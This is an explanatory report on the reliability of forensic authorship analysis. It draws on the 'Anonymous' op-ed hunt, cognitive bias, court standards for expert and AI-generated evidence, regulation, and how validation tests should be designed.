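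Even a poor imitation may cause trouble. Verification methods test whether a text is close enough to a person's known writings, and the failed imitations did not meet that standard. The office program that ranks fifty employees by similarity has a lower standard, because a forged complaint only has to resemble A's emails more than it resembles anyone else's. A colleague with a grudge and access to years of A's email could therefore write a complaint that fails a proper verification test but still puts A at the top of the manager's list.

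## How does an uncertain result become a firm accusation?

A complaint forged to imitate someone's writing harms that person only once somebody believes the program's ranking. People choose which names to compare and which writing habits to count, then interpret the score and repeat it to others. Any of them can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The search for an anonymous official in Washington went wrong at several of these stages, and the real author later came forward.

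### The hunt for "Anonymous"

On 5 September 2018 the *New York Times* published an opinion article by an unnamed "senior official" in Donald Trump's administration, who claimed to be working with colleagues to frustrate parts of the president's agenda. Two days later Trump called on the Justice Department to investigate the author, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The same author published a book, *A Warning*, in November 2019. In October 2020 Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security, said he had written both. He had repeatedly denied it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Former DHS official says he wrote ‘Anonymous’ Trump critique* (2020).

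By then other people had pointed to at least four officials, partly or wholly because of their vocabulary.

| Official | Who pointed to them | Some of the words offered as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Pence, vice-president | Dan Bloom, podcast producer | "lodestar" |
| Jon Huntsman, ambassador to Russia | William Saletan, journalist | "malign", "moorings", "impetuous" |
| Jim Mattis, defence secretary | Donald Foster, retired professor | "first principles", "shared values", "robust military" |
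| Victoria Coates, deputy national security adviser | White House investigators | "first principles", "impetuous", "robust", "unmoor" |

The phrase "first principles" counted against both Mattis and Coates, and the word "impetuous" against both Huntsman and Coates. People who write about American foreign policy often use such words, so anyone who starts with a suspect in that field will find some of them in that person's writing. Shlomo Argamon, who had analysed the Sony hackers' messages, told Motherboard that naming an author from a word or two was "entirely useless".

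In Salon's *Right to remain Anonymous* (2018), Foster, whose article on the anthrax letters had pointed to the wrong man, warned against starting with a suspect and then looking for evidence. He reported 445 results for "lodestar" in a database of congressional documents, nearly all from people other than Pence. He also checked the hearing at which Huntsman had supposedly denounced Russia's "malign activity" and found that a senator had used the phrase.

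Foster then compared the language of several officials and argued, with many hedges, that the author might be Mattis. Taylor was not among the eight officials he listed. One of Foster's clues was the rare phrase "two-track presidency", which he traced to Ralph Nader, a frequent third-party candidate for president. Foster had no example of Mattis using the phrase, but he suggested that Mattis might have read Nader while considering a third-party run in 2016, which some conservatives had wanted him to make. An analyst who relies on guesses like this can link almost any phrase to almost any suspect.

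### Suspicion before measurement

The case against Coates came from a longer investigation. Sperry (2020), in *Here's 'Anonymous,' Trump Aides Say. And Here's How They Outed Her*, cited unnamed people who knew of the White House inquiry. They said investigators had dropped more than thirty suspects before settling on her. The investigators had decided that the anonymous author was a woman and a Middle East expert who had joined during the presidential transition. Coates also shared a literary agent with the author. According to the sources, investigators ran her published work through author-identification programs, and the style matched.

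Sperry doesn't mention a similar test on any other official, and the investigators declined to give him their analysis in detail, so outsiders can't tell whether her colleagues would have matched too. The investigators had looked for a conservative foreign-policy specialist, so finding someone who wrote like one added little to their case.

Coates's denials did not help her, because the book's author had promised to deny writing *A Warning*. Sperry therefore treated a flat denial from her agent as what one would expect if she were guilty. An innocent person's agent would also deny it, so the denial was almost no evidence either way. A former colleague made the better point that Coates had also denied it in a security clearance review, where lying is a crime.

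### What the analyst already knows

Contextual bias occurs when case information that an analysis doesn't need influences the analyst. The best-known experiments on it involve fingerprints. Ainsworth and Juola (2019), in *Who Wrote This?*, describe how the psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had previously judged a match. The researchers falsely told them that the prints came from a case in which the FBI had wrongly linked an Oregon lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three examiners then said the prints did not match, one couldn't decide, and one stood by the original answer.

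That story was unusually powerful, so Dror and David Charlton tried more ordinary ones. Six examiners each judged eight pairs of fingerprints from their own old cases. For half the pairs, they heard, for example, that the suspect had confessed or had been in jail at the time. Four of the six contradicted an earlier decision. That is two-thirds of the examiners, though Grant reports it as a change in two-thirds of cases. The misleading stories changed only about one decision in six.

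Eleven examiners are a small sample. *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, a review of such experiments by Curley and colleagues, cautions that flawed methods and a lack of realism limit what the experiments can show. But similar effects appear in other fields. *Are Digital Forensics Experts prone to bias?*, by Berney-Edwards, describes a University of Oslo study that gave examiners from eight countries the same hard drive with different stories about its owner. Those who heard that she might be innocent recorded the fewest traces of evidence. Since the files were the same, the story had affected what the examiners noticed.

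The closest evidence about written documents concerns handwriting. In experiments by Jeff Kukucka and Saul Kassin in 2014, people without forensic training were more likely to decide that a suspect had written a robber's note if they knew he had confessed, even though he had later withdrawn the confession. Context can also influence language models, as it did Claude Fable 5 in the test with the biology exam answers.

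Fingerprint examiners can work without knowing the details of a case, but a linguist analyzing a threatening letter has to read the threat. Grant notes that nobody can wholly shield an analyst from case details that are in the evidence. He also considers the wish to help a victim a source of bias, including in his own work on the Barot terrorism case. Software doesn't remove the risk of bias, because a person still chooses the comparison texts, the features and the settings.

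Grant's solution is to split the work between a case manager and an analyst. The manager deals with the client and decides whether the texts are good enough to analyse. The analyst, who ideally doesn't know which side is paying, at first receives only the known writings and lists the habits that distinguish the candidates. The analyst can't change that list after seeing the questioned text. If there is enough material, the manager holds back a few known writings to test whether the analyst can attribute them correctly. Grant has used this method in about twenty cases.

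An office manager who has read the complaint, suspects A and runs the program alone has none of these protections, and trying to be unbiased is a poor substitute for them. Ainsworth and Juola cite a survey of more than 400 forensic practitioners in which few thought that bias could affect their own judgments, and many of those few believed they could overcome it by trying.

### Choosing the habits that fit

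In *Coates' Linguistic Fingerprints Appear to Match Those of 'Anonymous'*, the journalist Sperry (2020) made his own comparison of Coates's writings with the anonymous texts. He listed almost sixty words and phrases that appeared in both, including "albeit", "lament", "pernicious" and "sextant". He conceded that no single example was conclusive but argued that so many parallels were unlikely to be a coincidence.

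How much a list of shared uncommon words proves depends on how many words could have been on it. Suppose there are 1,500 words about as uncommon as "pernicious", and an educated person who writes several books uses a fifth of them. Two unrelated writers would each use 300 of these words and share about 60 by chance. Each would also use 240 that the other did not, and a list of similarities leaves those out.

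Omitting the differences between a suspect's writing and a questioned text can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an analyst checks the text for twenty of the suspect's writing habits, all independent of one another. Each habit would appear half the time if the suspect wrote the text and a tenth of the time if someone else did. A habit that appears then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and a missing habit has a ratio of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the suspect is innocent, typically two of the twenty will appear. If the analyst reports only those two, the evidence favours guilt by 25 to 1. If the analyst reports all twenty, it favours innocence by about 1,600 to 1.

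An uncertain result can become a firm accusation even when the analyst is honest. Someone who already suspects Coates will remember seeing "sextant" in her work and won't notice the words in the questioned text that she never uses. *Authorship Studies and the Dark Side of Social Media Analytics* (Juola, 2020) argues that successful studies using different function words are a sign of robust methods, not cherry-picking. That is a fair defence of a field that can test its methods on texts of known authorship, but it doesn't protect a suspect from an analyst who chooses the features after reading the questioned text.

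### Deferring to software

People often give too much weight to a computer's suggestion, a habit psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid. When the aid failed to flag a problem, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended the wrong action, its users followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although the instruments showed it was wrong.

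Even experts defer to rankings. In 2012 Dror and colleagues inserted 3,680 lists of possible matches from a fingerprint database into the normal work of 23 examiners and varied where the correct print appeared. The examiners were more likely to wrongly identify a print near the top of a list, even when the correct one was further down. A manager who reads fifty employees' emails in order of their similarity to a disputed text is in much the same position but lacks an examiner's training.

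Judges don't always defer to expert evidence. Grant describes an English dispute over a will in which an expert relied heavily on a computational analysis and could not adequately explain its result. The judge criticised the evidence and disregarded it.

### What readers make of the conclusion

An expert who avoids these mistakes still has to explain what the result means. British forensic scientists have used a scale that translates likelihood ratios into words, with "moderate support" for ratios from 10 to 100. The ratio of 95 from the office example would count as "moderate support" however many possible authors there were, so the directors can't tell from the phrase alone how likely A is to be guilty.

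Lay people don't always exaggerate such evidence. In two experiments by Kristy Martire and colleagues (2013), about 900 people read a summary of a theft trial with expert evidence of different strengths. Participants changed their beliefs much less than Bayes' rule required. When the expert's evidence weakly supported guilt, they tended to become *less* sure that the defendant was guilty, especially if the expert expressed its strength in words. Perhaps they assumed that a prosecutor with only weak support had no case.

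William Thompson and Eryn Newman (2015) tested 541 people on DNA and shoeprint evidence. Participants gave more weight to stronger DNA evidence however the expert expressed its strength. With shoeprints, they did so only when the expert gave the chance that a random person would match, not a likelihood ratio or its verbal equivalent. Many also confused the strength of the evidence with the probability that the suspect was the source. Readers' beliefs about a technique therefore affect how they interpret the number, and someone who has heard how a computer exposed J.K. Rowling may expect a great deal from stylometry.

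Each retelling can also remove a qualification. A laboratory might report moderate support for A as the author among the fifty staff tested. The manager then tells the directors that the analysis points to A, and a director tells a colleague that A wrote the complaint. In the Washington case, one of Sperry's sources ended up saying simply, "It's her".

### Why an analyst might refuse

After the op-ed appeared, a news organisation asked Patrick Juola, who had worked on the Rowling case, to analyse it. Ainsworth and Juola do not record his answer, but they set out strong reasons to refuse. Anyone he named would probably lose their job, suspected sympathisers might lose theirs, and the accusation could end careers and affect elections. They conclude that only a scientifically validated analysis could justify these risks.

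The evidence was also poor. The article had fewer than a thousand words, and newspaper editors had probably tidied its punctuation. Speechwriters write many officials' speeches, so the speeches are unreliable samples of the officials' own style. Nobody outside the newspaper had a complete list of candidates. If there were an even chance that an analyst's list included the author, and the analyst picked the author four times in five when the name was there, the analyst would accuse an innocent person 60% of the time.

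Some commentary was far more confident. A reader of the linguistics blog Language Log (2018) quoted the *Washington Post* as reporting that forensic linguists thought it "virtually inevitable" that the author would be exposed. The author, Taylor, stayed anonymous for more than two years, then chose to identify himself.

Even a correct attribution would have raised an ethical question, because it would have exposed Taylor to a president who was demanding an investigation. People can reasonably disagree about whether he deserved anonymity, since he was an unelected official obstructing an elected president. But an analyst who names the author takes a side in that argument, and the people who commission the analysis control what happens next.

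### The people wrongly taken for the source

In December 2019 Peter Navarro, a trade adviser to Trump, reportedly wrote a 15-page memo on the identity of the author known as "Anonymous". The memo didn't name Coates but described someone recognisably like her, according to The Independent's *Top Trump adviser had colleague exiled from White House*. Political Wire's *Peter Navarro Hunts for 'Anonymous'* (2020) notes that Navarro's inquiry included a close study of the author's language. Trump's chief of staff reportedly said he had no time for the memo.

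Weeks later Coates moved to the Department of Energy. An unnamed official blamed the memo, but the White House denied that the rumours had caused the move, according to the Washington Examiner's *Former NSC aide who was reassigned now cleared of suspicions*. She remained under public suspicion until Taylor came forward in October 2020. Sperry's sources also said that investigators were looking at four or more other staff as her supposed accomplices, so the mistaken suspicion spread to people whose writing nobody had mentioned.

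Anyone who writes like a whistleblower or works on the same subject can be harmed in the same way. This gives staff a reason to discourage colleagues from complaining and to avoid putting criticism in writing. Academic reviewers are also at risk, because their anonymity now depends partly on how much of their writing a language model has processed. A complainant can weaken the traces of their style by having a chatbot rewrite the letter, but readers may then dismiss it as machine-made.

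Until recently, an executive who wanted to identify an anonymous complainant usually needed help. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written anonymous letters about a colleague he had recruited. He had to involve the bank's security staff, who did not find the author, and in 2018 British regulators fined him £642,430. Today an executive could paste such a letter into a chatbot alone, with nobody there to object. A wrong answer could turn the executive against an employee who never learns why.

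### Disputes at work

Ainsworth and Juola list several workplace disputes over authorship, some of them based on real cases. In one, an employer fired a man for sending racially offensive emails to his supervisor, and he replied that several colleagues could have used his computer. Login records in such a case identify the machine but not the person typing, so an analysis of style could help. In another, a university dean is the target of defamatory posts and suspects a professor who was denied tenure. The article does not report a tribunal's view of the analysis in either dispute. Most employment disputes end in private hearings or settlements, so rulings on this kind of evidence are hard to find.

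A better-documented ruling concerned a tribunal's assistant. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to former owners of the oil company Yukos. Russia challenged the award, relying partly on a stylistic analysis in which Carole Chaski concluded that the assistant, Martin Valasek, had written more than half of the award's sections. In 2020 the Hague Court of Appeal called this analysis and a supporting one "problematic", because several people may write and revise a single passage of a judgment. It also held that drafting by Valasek would not have been improper, since the arbitrators had taken responsibility for the text.

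Grant was one of the experts who criticised the analysis, so his account is not neutral, but the court's reasoning would apply in many workplaces. An employer who proves that A typed a complaint has not proved that A invented its contents, leaked a document or broke a rule.

### Victims of anonymous writers

Refusing to analyse a text can also leave people in danger. The Pew Research Center found in 2021 that 41% of American adults had experienced online harassment, and a victim who doesn't know the sender may have to suspect everyone. Ainsworth and Juola describe a ransom note with instructions for the family to leave money on the "devil strip", a term people around Akron, Ohio, use for the grass beside a road. The linguist Roger Shuy recognised it, and police investigated the only suspect from that area, who was later convicted.

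In another investigation, Robert Leonard compared letters supposedly from a stalker with letters supposedly from a serial killer. Both sets contained some contracted negatives, such as "can't", but never "I'm", and both repeated verbs in the same unusual, ironic way. Leonard concluded that one person had probably written them all. When police confronted the suspect with this evidence, he confessed.

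Stylistic analysis can also help people whom others doubt. The asylum seeker whose anonymous articles Juola analysed eventually won his case. A court overturned the convictions of William Power and five other men for the 1974 Birmingham pub bombings. Coulthard's analysis of a confession attributed to Power indicated that he probably had not written the incriminating part.

If the office note had threatened to kill the manager, waiting for certainty would be dangerous. Police could use the ranking to decide whose phone and building records to check first. They would need to keep the ranking from the staff, because A's colleagues may remember the suspicion long after the records have cleared A.

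## What do courts and disciplinary bodies require of such evidence?

If the phone and building records neither clear A nor point to anyone else, whether the ranking is enough to punish A depends heavily on who decides. A criminal court might refuse to admit the ranking as evidence, while an employer or a university panel could act on it.

### How sure the decision-maker must be

Criminal courts convict only if the evidence proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In England, judges now usually tell jurors that they must be sure of the defendant's guilt. Civil courts use a lower standard, "more likely than not", which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities and Americans call the preponderance of the evidence. Some American proceedings use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence".

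Judges avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt, but one possible number comes from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the odds of guilt exceed 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is even odds, the civil standard.

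Dividing the threshold odds by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio that a stylometric result must reach if there is no other evidence.

| Possible authors, all equally likely | Ratio needed for "more likely than not" | Ratio needed for odds of 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | More than 1 | 10 |
| 50 | More than 49 | 490 |
| 1,000 | More than 999 | 9,990 |

A match from the best system in the Japanese blog study had a ratio of about 10. In an office of fifty, such a match falls well short of even the civil standard of proof. It could matter a great deal if other evidence had already narrowed the possible authors to two.

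Disciplinary panels also differ from criminal courts in who checks the evidence. In a jury trial, the judge decides whether jurors may hear an expert, partly because jurors might trust the expert too much. A panel has no separate jury, so the same people decide what evidence to consider and how much weight to give it. The rules of evidence don't normally bind panels, and they can consider a report even if its author never answers questions. Panels are less formal because they cannot imprison anyone or compel witnesses to attend, and they have to decide many cases cheaply. But courts often exclude a method because nobody has shown that it works, and using that method before a panel doesn't make it more accurate.

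### The American test for experts

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. It suggested asking whether the method has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. General acceptance had been the only test since the *Frye* decision of 1923, and some states still use that test. Ainsworth and Juola argue that testing and error rates are the factors that best guarantee reliability.

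Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets out this duty. Since December 2023, it has required the party offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the jury, is based on enough facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert reliably applied. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts these rules, explains that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight, letting the jury hear a questionable expert and decide how much to believe.

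The preponderance standard in Rule 702 applies only to whether the jury may hear the evidence, so a judge in a criminal trial can properly admit an authorship analysis that is much too weak to support a conviction.

An expert could accurately report a method's average error rate in court, yet that figure could be badly wrong for the two people in the dispute. In *Best Practices and Admissibility of Forensic Author Identification*, Chaski (2013) tested how well three measurements of punctuation could separate ten writers, using about 2,000 words by each. Across every possible pair of writers, the average accuracy was 79.8%, but it was 100% for one pair and 47%, no better than guessing, for another.

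### Four rulings on authorship experts

American courts have published few decisions on this evidence, and those decisions conflict. Shim (2022), in *Forensic Linguistics*, describes the 1976 trial of Patricia Hearst, the kidnapped newspaper heiress, at which a federal court in California excluded expert testimony on whether she could have written certain texts. The court held that psycholinguistics was not generally accepted and that authorship had little bearing on the main issue, her state of mind.

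In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), James Fitzgerald, an FBI agent who had worked on the Unabomber case, wanted to testify that the defendant had written disputed documents. The New Jersey court found that his approach had no known error rate, recognised standards, meaningful peer review or system for accrediting experts. It let him describe similarities and differences between the documents but not say who wrote them. In *United States v. Zajac* (2010), a Utah court imposed the same limit, although it accepted that Fitzgerald, who by then had a master's degree in linguistics, was a qualified expert and that personal knowledge and experience could be a reliable basis for his testimony.

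Even under the compromise, a list of similarities can mislead jurors who don't know how common each one is. According to Chaski, Fitzgerald treated the spelling "don;t" in the Van Wyk documents as a unique marker, although it appeared only in typed pages and the handwritten ones had the normal "don't". She considers it a typical beginner's typing error, because the apostrophe on a typewriter needs the shift key. Chaski promotes a rival method, but anyone can check her point about the keyboard.

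In 2020 a Florida court went further and ruled that the linguist Robert Leonard could give the jury his opinion that the disputed documents were "consistent with" the defendant's language patterns. The defendant argued that the method was unreliable. The court replied that other experts had reviewed it and federal courts had relied on it, and that academic debate about best practice affected the weight of the opinion, not its admissibility. Shim doesn't name the case, but it is almost certainly *Kleiman v. Wright*, a dispute about bitcoins with Craig Wright, who claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto. It is the only Florida decision from 2020 listed in *‘A shifting precipice of unsettled law’?* (Dundon, 2023), a survey of how American courts treat such testimony.

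The Florida reasoning looks weaker now. Academic disagreement alone is still not enough to exclude an expert, but since the 2023 amendment a judge can't leave the jury to decide whether the method is reliable. The wording of the opinion is also a problem, because jurors can't tell from "consistent with" how many other people would fit.

### When there is no expert to question

Rule 702 covers expert testimony, and the office manager is not an expert. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no American evidence rule squarely stops a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit, according to an article abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

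A proposed Rule 707 would have closed this gap in the federal courts. The 2025 version, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, applied the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Many commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that unexplained AI output was already reaching criminal trials.

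The Advisory Committee rewrote the rule in May 2026 but did not send it forward. The redraft covers "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This definition would include an AI-text detector, a program that ranks suspects and a chatbot that names one. The party offering the output would normally have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The other side would also be entitled to reasonable notice.

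As of December 2026, Rule 707 is still a draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving the project.

Bellin would instead treat what an AI system "told" a witness as hearsay. The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them, with many exceptions. The Advisory Committee thinks the rule probably doesn't fit, because it exists to secure cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's approach makes most sense for the office manager, since a chatbot's answer "A wrote it" closely resembles gossip from an absent colleague. Rule 702 still seems a better fit than the hearsay rule for testimony from an expert with a tested program.

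A separate draft, Rule 901(c), deals with fabricated evidence and could help or hinder someone framed by a forger. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), it would apply to documents as well as recordings. Suppose a colleague used a chatbot to forge an email in A's style. A would first have to produce evidence of the forgery, such as odd timestamps or a missing original file. The party relying on the email would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. The committee has not approved this draft either.

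### The cusum technique in criminal appeals

English judges had no equivalent of the *Daubert* test in the early 1990s, and several defendants relied on cusum (short for cumulative sum), a method that later failed when tested. Andrew Morton, a Scottish minister who studied the authorship of ancient texts, developed it to detect whether somebody had inserted words into another person's text.

The analyst counts the words in each sentence, subtracts the average sentence length, and keeps a running total of the differences:

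Sₖ = Σ (xᵢ − x̄), adding up sentences 1 to k

Here xᵢ is the length of sentence i and x̄ is the average length. The analyst then does the same for a supposed habit, such as the number of two- and three-letter words in each sentence.

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words (average 10) | 10 | 14 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Running total | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Short words (average 4) | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
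| Running total | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In this invented example, the two lines coincide if the analyst draws the second at twice the scale of the first. Morton took matching lines as a sign of a single author, and a gap between them as a sign that a second person had contributed. But long sentences contain more words of almost every kind, so the lines tend to move together whoever is writing. The analyst also had to judge by eye whether a gap was big enough to matter.

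*Forensic Stylometry* (Holmes and Tweedie, 1995) lists cases in which defence lawyers used cusum charts to challenge confessions. In July 1991 the charts were vital in persuading appeal judges in London that Tommy McCrossen's conviction was wrong. Defence lawyers also used them that year in the trials of Frank Beck in Leicester and Vincent Connell in Dublin, and in the case of Nicky Kelly, whom the Irish government pardoned in April 1992.

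Sandford, Aked and colleagues then tested the assumptions in *A critical examination of assumptions underlying the cusum technique of forensic linguistics*. They measured five of the habits Morton used in his technique and found that these varied as much within one person's language as between different people's, and that people's habits differ between speech and writing. The second finding is a serious problem for a disputed confession, which is supposed to be a record of speech.

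Canter, in *Investigation into the claim of weighted Cusum in authorship attribution studies*, tested weighted Cusum, a more formal version of the Cusum technique, on 63 texts. The method flagged three texts as having more than one author, but all three had a single author. It missed all 21 texts that had several authors.

This shows that a court can be impressed by a chart with no known error rate, and that untested evidence can help the defence as easily as the prosecution. It does not show that McCrossen was guilty or that his confession was genuine. Since 2014, practice directions for the English criminal courts have listed questions for judges to ask about an expert's reliability, including the quality of the data and the margin of uncertainty.

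### Forensic regulators and ISO 21043

In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities statutory code of practice* (2025), issued under a 2021 Act, sets requirements for people who produce scientific evidence in criminal cases. The first version of the code took effect in October 2023.

Researchers often cite October 2026 as the deadline for the main forensic disciplines in England and Wales to report their conclusions as likelihood ratios. They trace it to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Development of Evaluative Opinions* (2021), an appendix to an earlier code without statutory force. The Regulator's newer guidance, *Forensic science activities interpretation and communication*, is looser. Experts should weigh their findings under at least one pair of competing explanations, usually the prosecution's and the defence's, and should "typically" express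 the result as a likelihood ratio, in numbers or in words. An expert who writes "moderate support" can therefore follow the guidance without giving the court a figure.

It is unclear whether these rules cover authorship analysis. The 2021 Act defines forensic science activities broadly, as the use of scientific methods to investigate crime or prepare evidence for criminal trials, which includes a linguist's report for the prosecution. But an expert has to follow the Code only for activities that it defines and makes subject to its requirements. In 2025 the Forensic Science Regulator removed the requirement from some activities that still lacked a suitable model of regulation. A defence lawyer should therefore ask an authorship expert which activity on the Code's list, if any, the report falls under.

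A breach of the Code does not automatically make evidence inadmissible. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 and the Forensic Science Regulator’s Code* tells prosecutors not to reject evidence for that reason alone, since a breach will often affect only its weight. The Code does not apply to universities or private employers unless a criminal case follows.

ISO 21043 is an international standard for forensic science, with parts on vocabulary, the collection of items, analysis, interpretation and reporting. The International Organization for Standardization published the last three in 2025. The standard is general enough for a linguist to follow, and its part on interpretation supports the likelihood-ratio approach. It is voluntary unless a law, contract or accreditation body requires it.

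### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it lists by purpose. Providers of these systems must document their accuracy, manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment that year had postponed the duties for the listed purposes from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. No category mentions authorship, so whether these duties apply to authorship analysis depends on how courts and regulators read the wording.

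| High-risk purpose | A clear example | Authorship tools |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests | Software that watches an online exam | Doubtful for a detector that a lecturer runs on an essay written at home |
| Decisions about dismissal, or monitoring workers' behaviour | Software that scores employees for managers | Probably covers a product sold for tracing anonymous messages to staff |
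| Helping police evaluate the reliability of evidence | A program that judges whether a confession is genuine | Arguable for a program that ranks suspects, since it produces evidence and does not assess it |
| Helping judges interpret facts and law | A program that weighs the case file | May cover a tool used on the court's behalf, but not one used by a party's expert |

The words "during tests" matter most for students, because the detectors behind most accusations fall outside that category if the phrase means supervised exams. A detector could still fall under the category for systems that evaluate learning outcomes if a university let its score decide the mark.

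Whether a system is on the list depends on the purpose for which its provider supplies it, so a general chatbot isn't high-risk simply because a manager could misuse it. But an organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. This could happen to an employer that set up a chatbot to identify complainants and decide whom to dismiss. An analyst who calculates Burrows's Delta in a spreadsheet probably isn't using an AI system, although the resulting accusation would be just as serious.

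The Act also regulates biometric identification, but it is unclear whether writing style counts as biometric data. Nini and colleagues call grammar a behavioural biometric, whereas the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices classify typing rhythm as biometric data but not written text. That classification concerns emotion recognition, so it only suggests how the Act might apply to authorship analysis.

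European data protection law already applies and may help an accused person sooner. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score could itself be such a decision if lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a university that nearly always follows a detector's score could not avoid the restriction by having a lecturer formally approve the result.

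### Notice, disclosure and a chance to answer

The rights of an accused student or employee vary more by country and type of institution than by the kind of evidence.

| Decision-maker | Notice and evidence | Chance to answer | How sure it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| University in England or Wales | The allegation and the evidence, before any hearing | Yes, usually with an appeal | Normally the balance of probabilities |
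| Public university in the United States | The charge and an explanation of the evidence | Yes, with more formality for serious penalties | Usually whatever its own code says |
| Employer in Great Britain | Written notice, normally with copies of written evidence | A meeting with a companion present, and an appeal | A reasonable belief after a reasonable investigation |
| Private American employer without a union or contract | Usually nothing | Usually none | No general standard |

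The first row reflects the advice of the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales and expects the university to prove its case. American public universities must provide constitutional due process. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that even a short school suspension requires notice and, if the pupil denies the charge, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to reply. Private universities mainly have to follow their own rules, as Adelphi learned when a judge overturned its finding against Orion Newby. The British employment rules come from a code by Acas, a public body that deals with workplace disputes. If an employer unreasonably ignores the code, a tribunal can raise the employee's compensation by up to 25%.

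These rules usually entitle the accused to see the evidence, but they rarely specify what must be disclosed when software produced it. A screenshot that reads "87% AI" might satisfy a duty to disclose, yet the student can't answer it without knowing which program and version produced it, what text the lecturer submitted, and how often the program wrongly flags work of that kind. A student can ask for all of this, and if the panel can't supply the error rate, it also lacks information it needs to assess the score.

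These systems have no general rule that a score can never support a finding. Turnitin warns universities not to use its AI score as the sole basis for action against a student, but the warning doesn't bind a panel. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, 5% of them dishonest, a university that punished every flagged student would punish 95 innocent ones, even though 83% of the flags were right, which easily meets the balance of probabilities.

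Courts have long been uneasy about deciding cases on such figures alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver in Massachusetts said that a bus had forced her off the road, and only one company had a licence to run buses on that street. The state's highest court held that this was not enough, because it made it more likely that the company was responsible but did not show that the bus belonged to it. Similarly, under the Australian case *Briginshaw v. Briginshaw* (1938), a civil tribunal should not find a serious allegation proved by "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences".

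A panel can follow up on both an eyewitness's testimony and a detector's score. It can ask the witness about the lighting, and it can ask the student to explain the essay's argument, show drafts or discuss a source. Some legal scholars overlook this when they argue that all evidence is probabilistic and that an eyewitness who is right 83% of the time is no better than a detector with the same record. A panel that stops at the score gives up the easiest way to find the 95 innocent students.

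In November 2023, an administrative court in Munich upheld a university's rejection of an applicant whose essay the university believed a chatbot had partly written. The evidence included a detector's result, but examiners had also compared the essay with other applicants' work and with one the same person had submitted a year earlier. These comparisons are evidence about the particular applicant, although an honest applicant may also write much better after a year's practice.

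British employers have more room for error than universities do. If A sued for unfair dismissal, the tribunal would apply *British Home Stores v. Burchell* (1978) and ask whether the company genuinely believed that A wrote the complaint, had reasonable grounds for that belief, and had investigated reasonably. It would not decide who wrote the complaint. A company that relied on the program's ranking alone would probably fail the *Burchell* test. One that also interviewed A, checked the login records and obtained an expert's report could pass it, even if Carla had written the complaint.

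## What validation would justify relying on a result?

To reduce the risk of punishing A for a complaint that Carla wrote, the company would have to validate its method before relying on it, by testing it on texts whose authors it knows and under conditions like those of the case. Good results on other kinds of text are a poor substitute. Clarke and Grant (2024), in *Impostors tending towards the wild*, report that the best programs in PAN, a long-running series of research competitions in authorship analysis, typically score above 93% when two texts share a genre but barely beat chance when they don't.

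### Building the test

The design starts from two competing statements. For the office complaint, one could be that A wrote it and the other that somebody else who knew about the manager's conduct wrote it. The second statement determines who belongs in the reference population, here former staff and contractors as well as the fifty employees. A looser alternative, such as "some other English speaker wrote it", would make A look guiltier than the evidence warrants, because colleagues share topics and jargon that most English speakers don't use. Nini and colleagues found that their method, LambdaG, is robust to small changes in the make-up of the reference population, but leaving out everyone who does A's job would be a larger change.

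The test should match the conditions of the case, such as a 700-word complaint and 5,000 words of A's email held by the company.

| Condition | In the office case | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 700 words against 5,000 | The same amounts from every test author |
| Genre | A formal letter against emails | One formal letter and some emails by each author |
| Topic | Emails and complaint both concern the manager | Different people writing about the same colleague or project |
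| Dates | Emails two to four years older than the complaint | The same gap |
| Language | Some staff learned English as adults | A similar mix, including people with A's first language |

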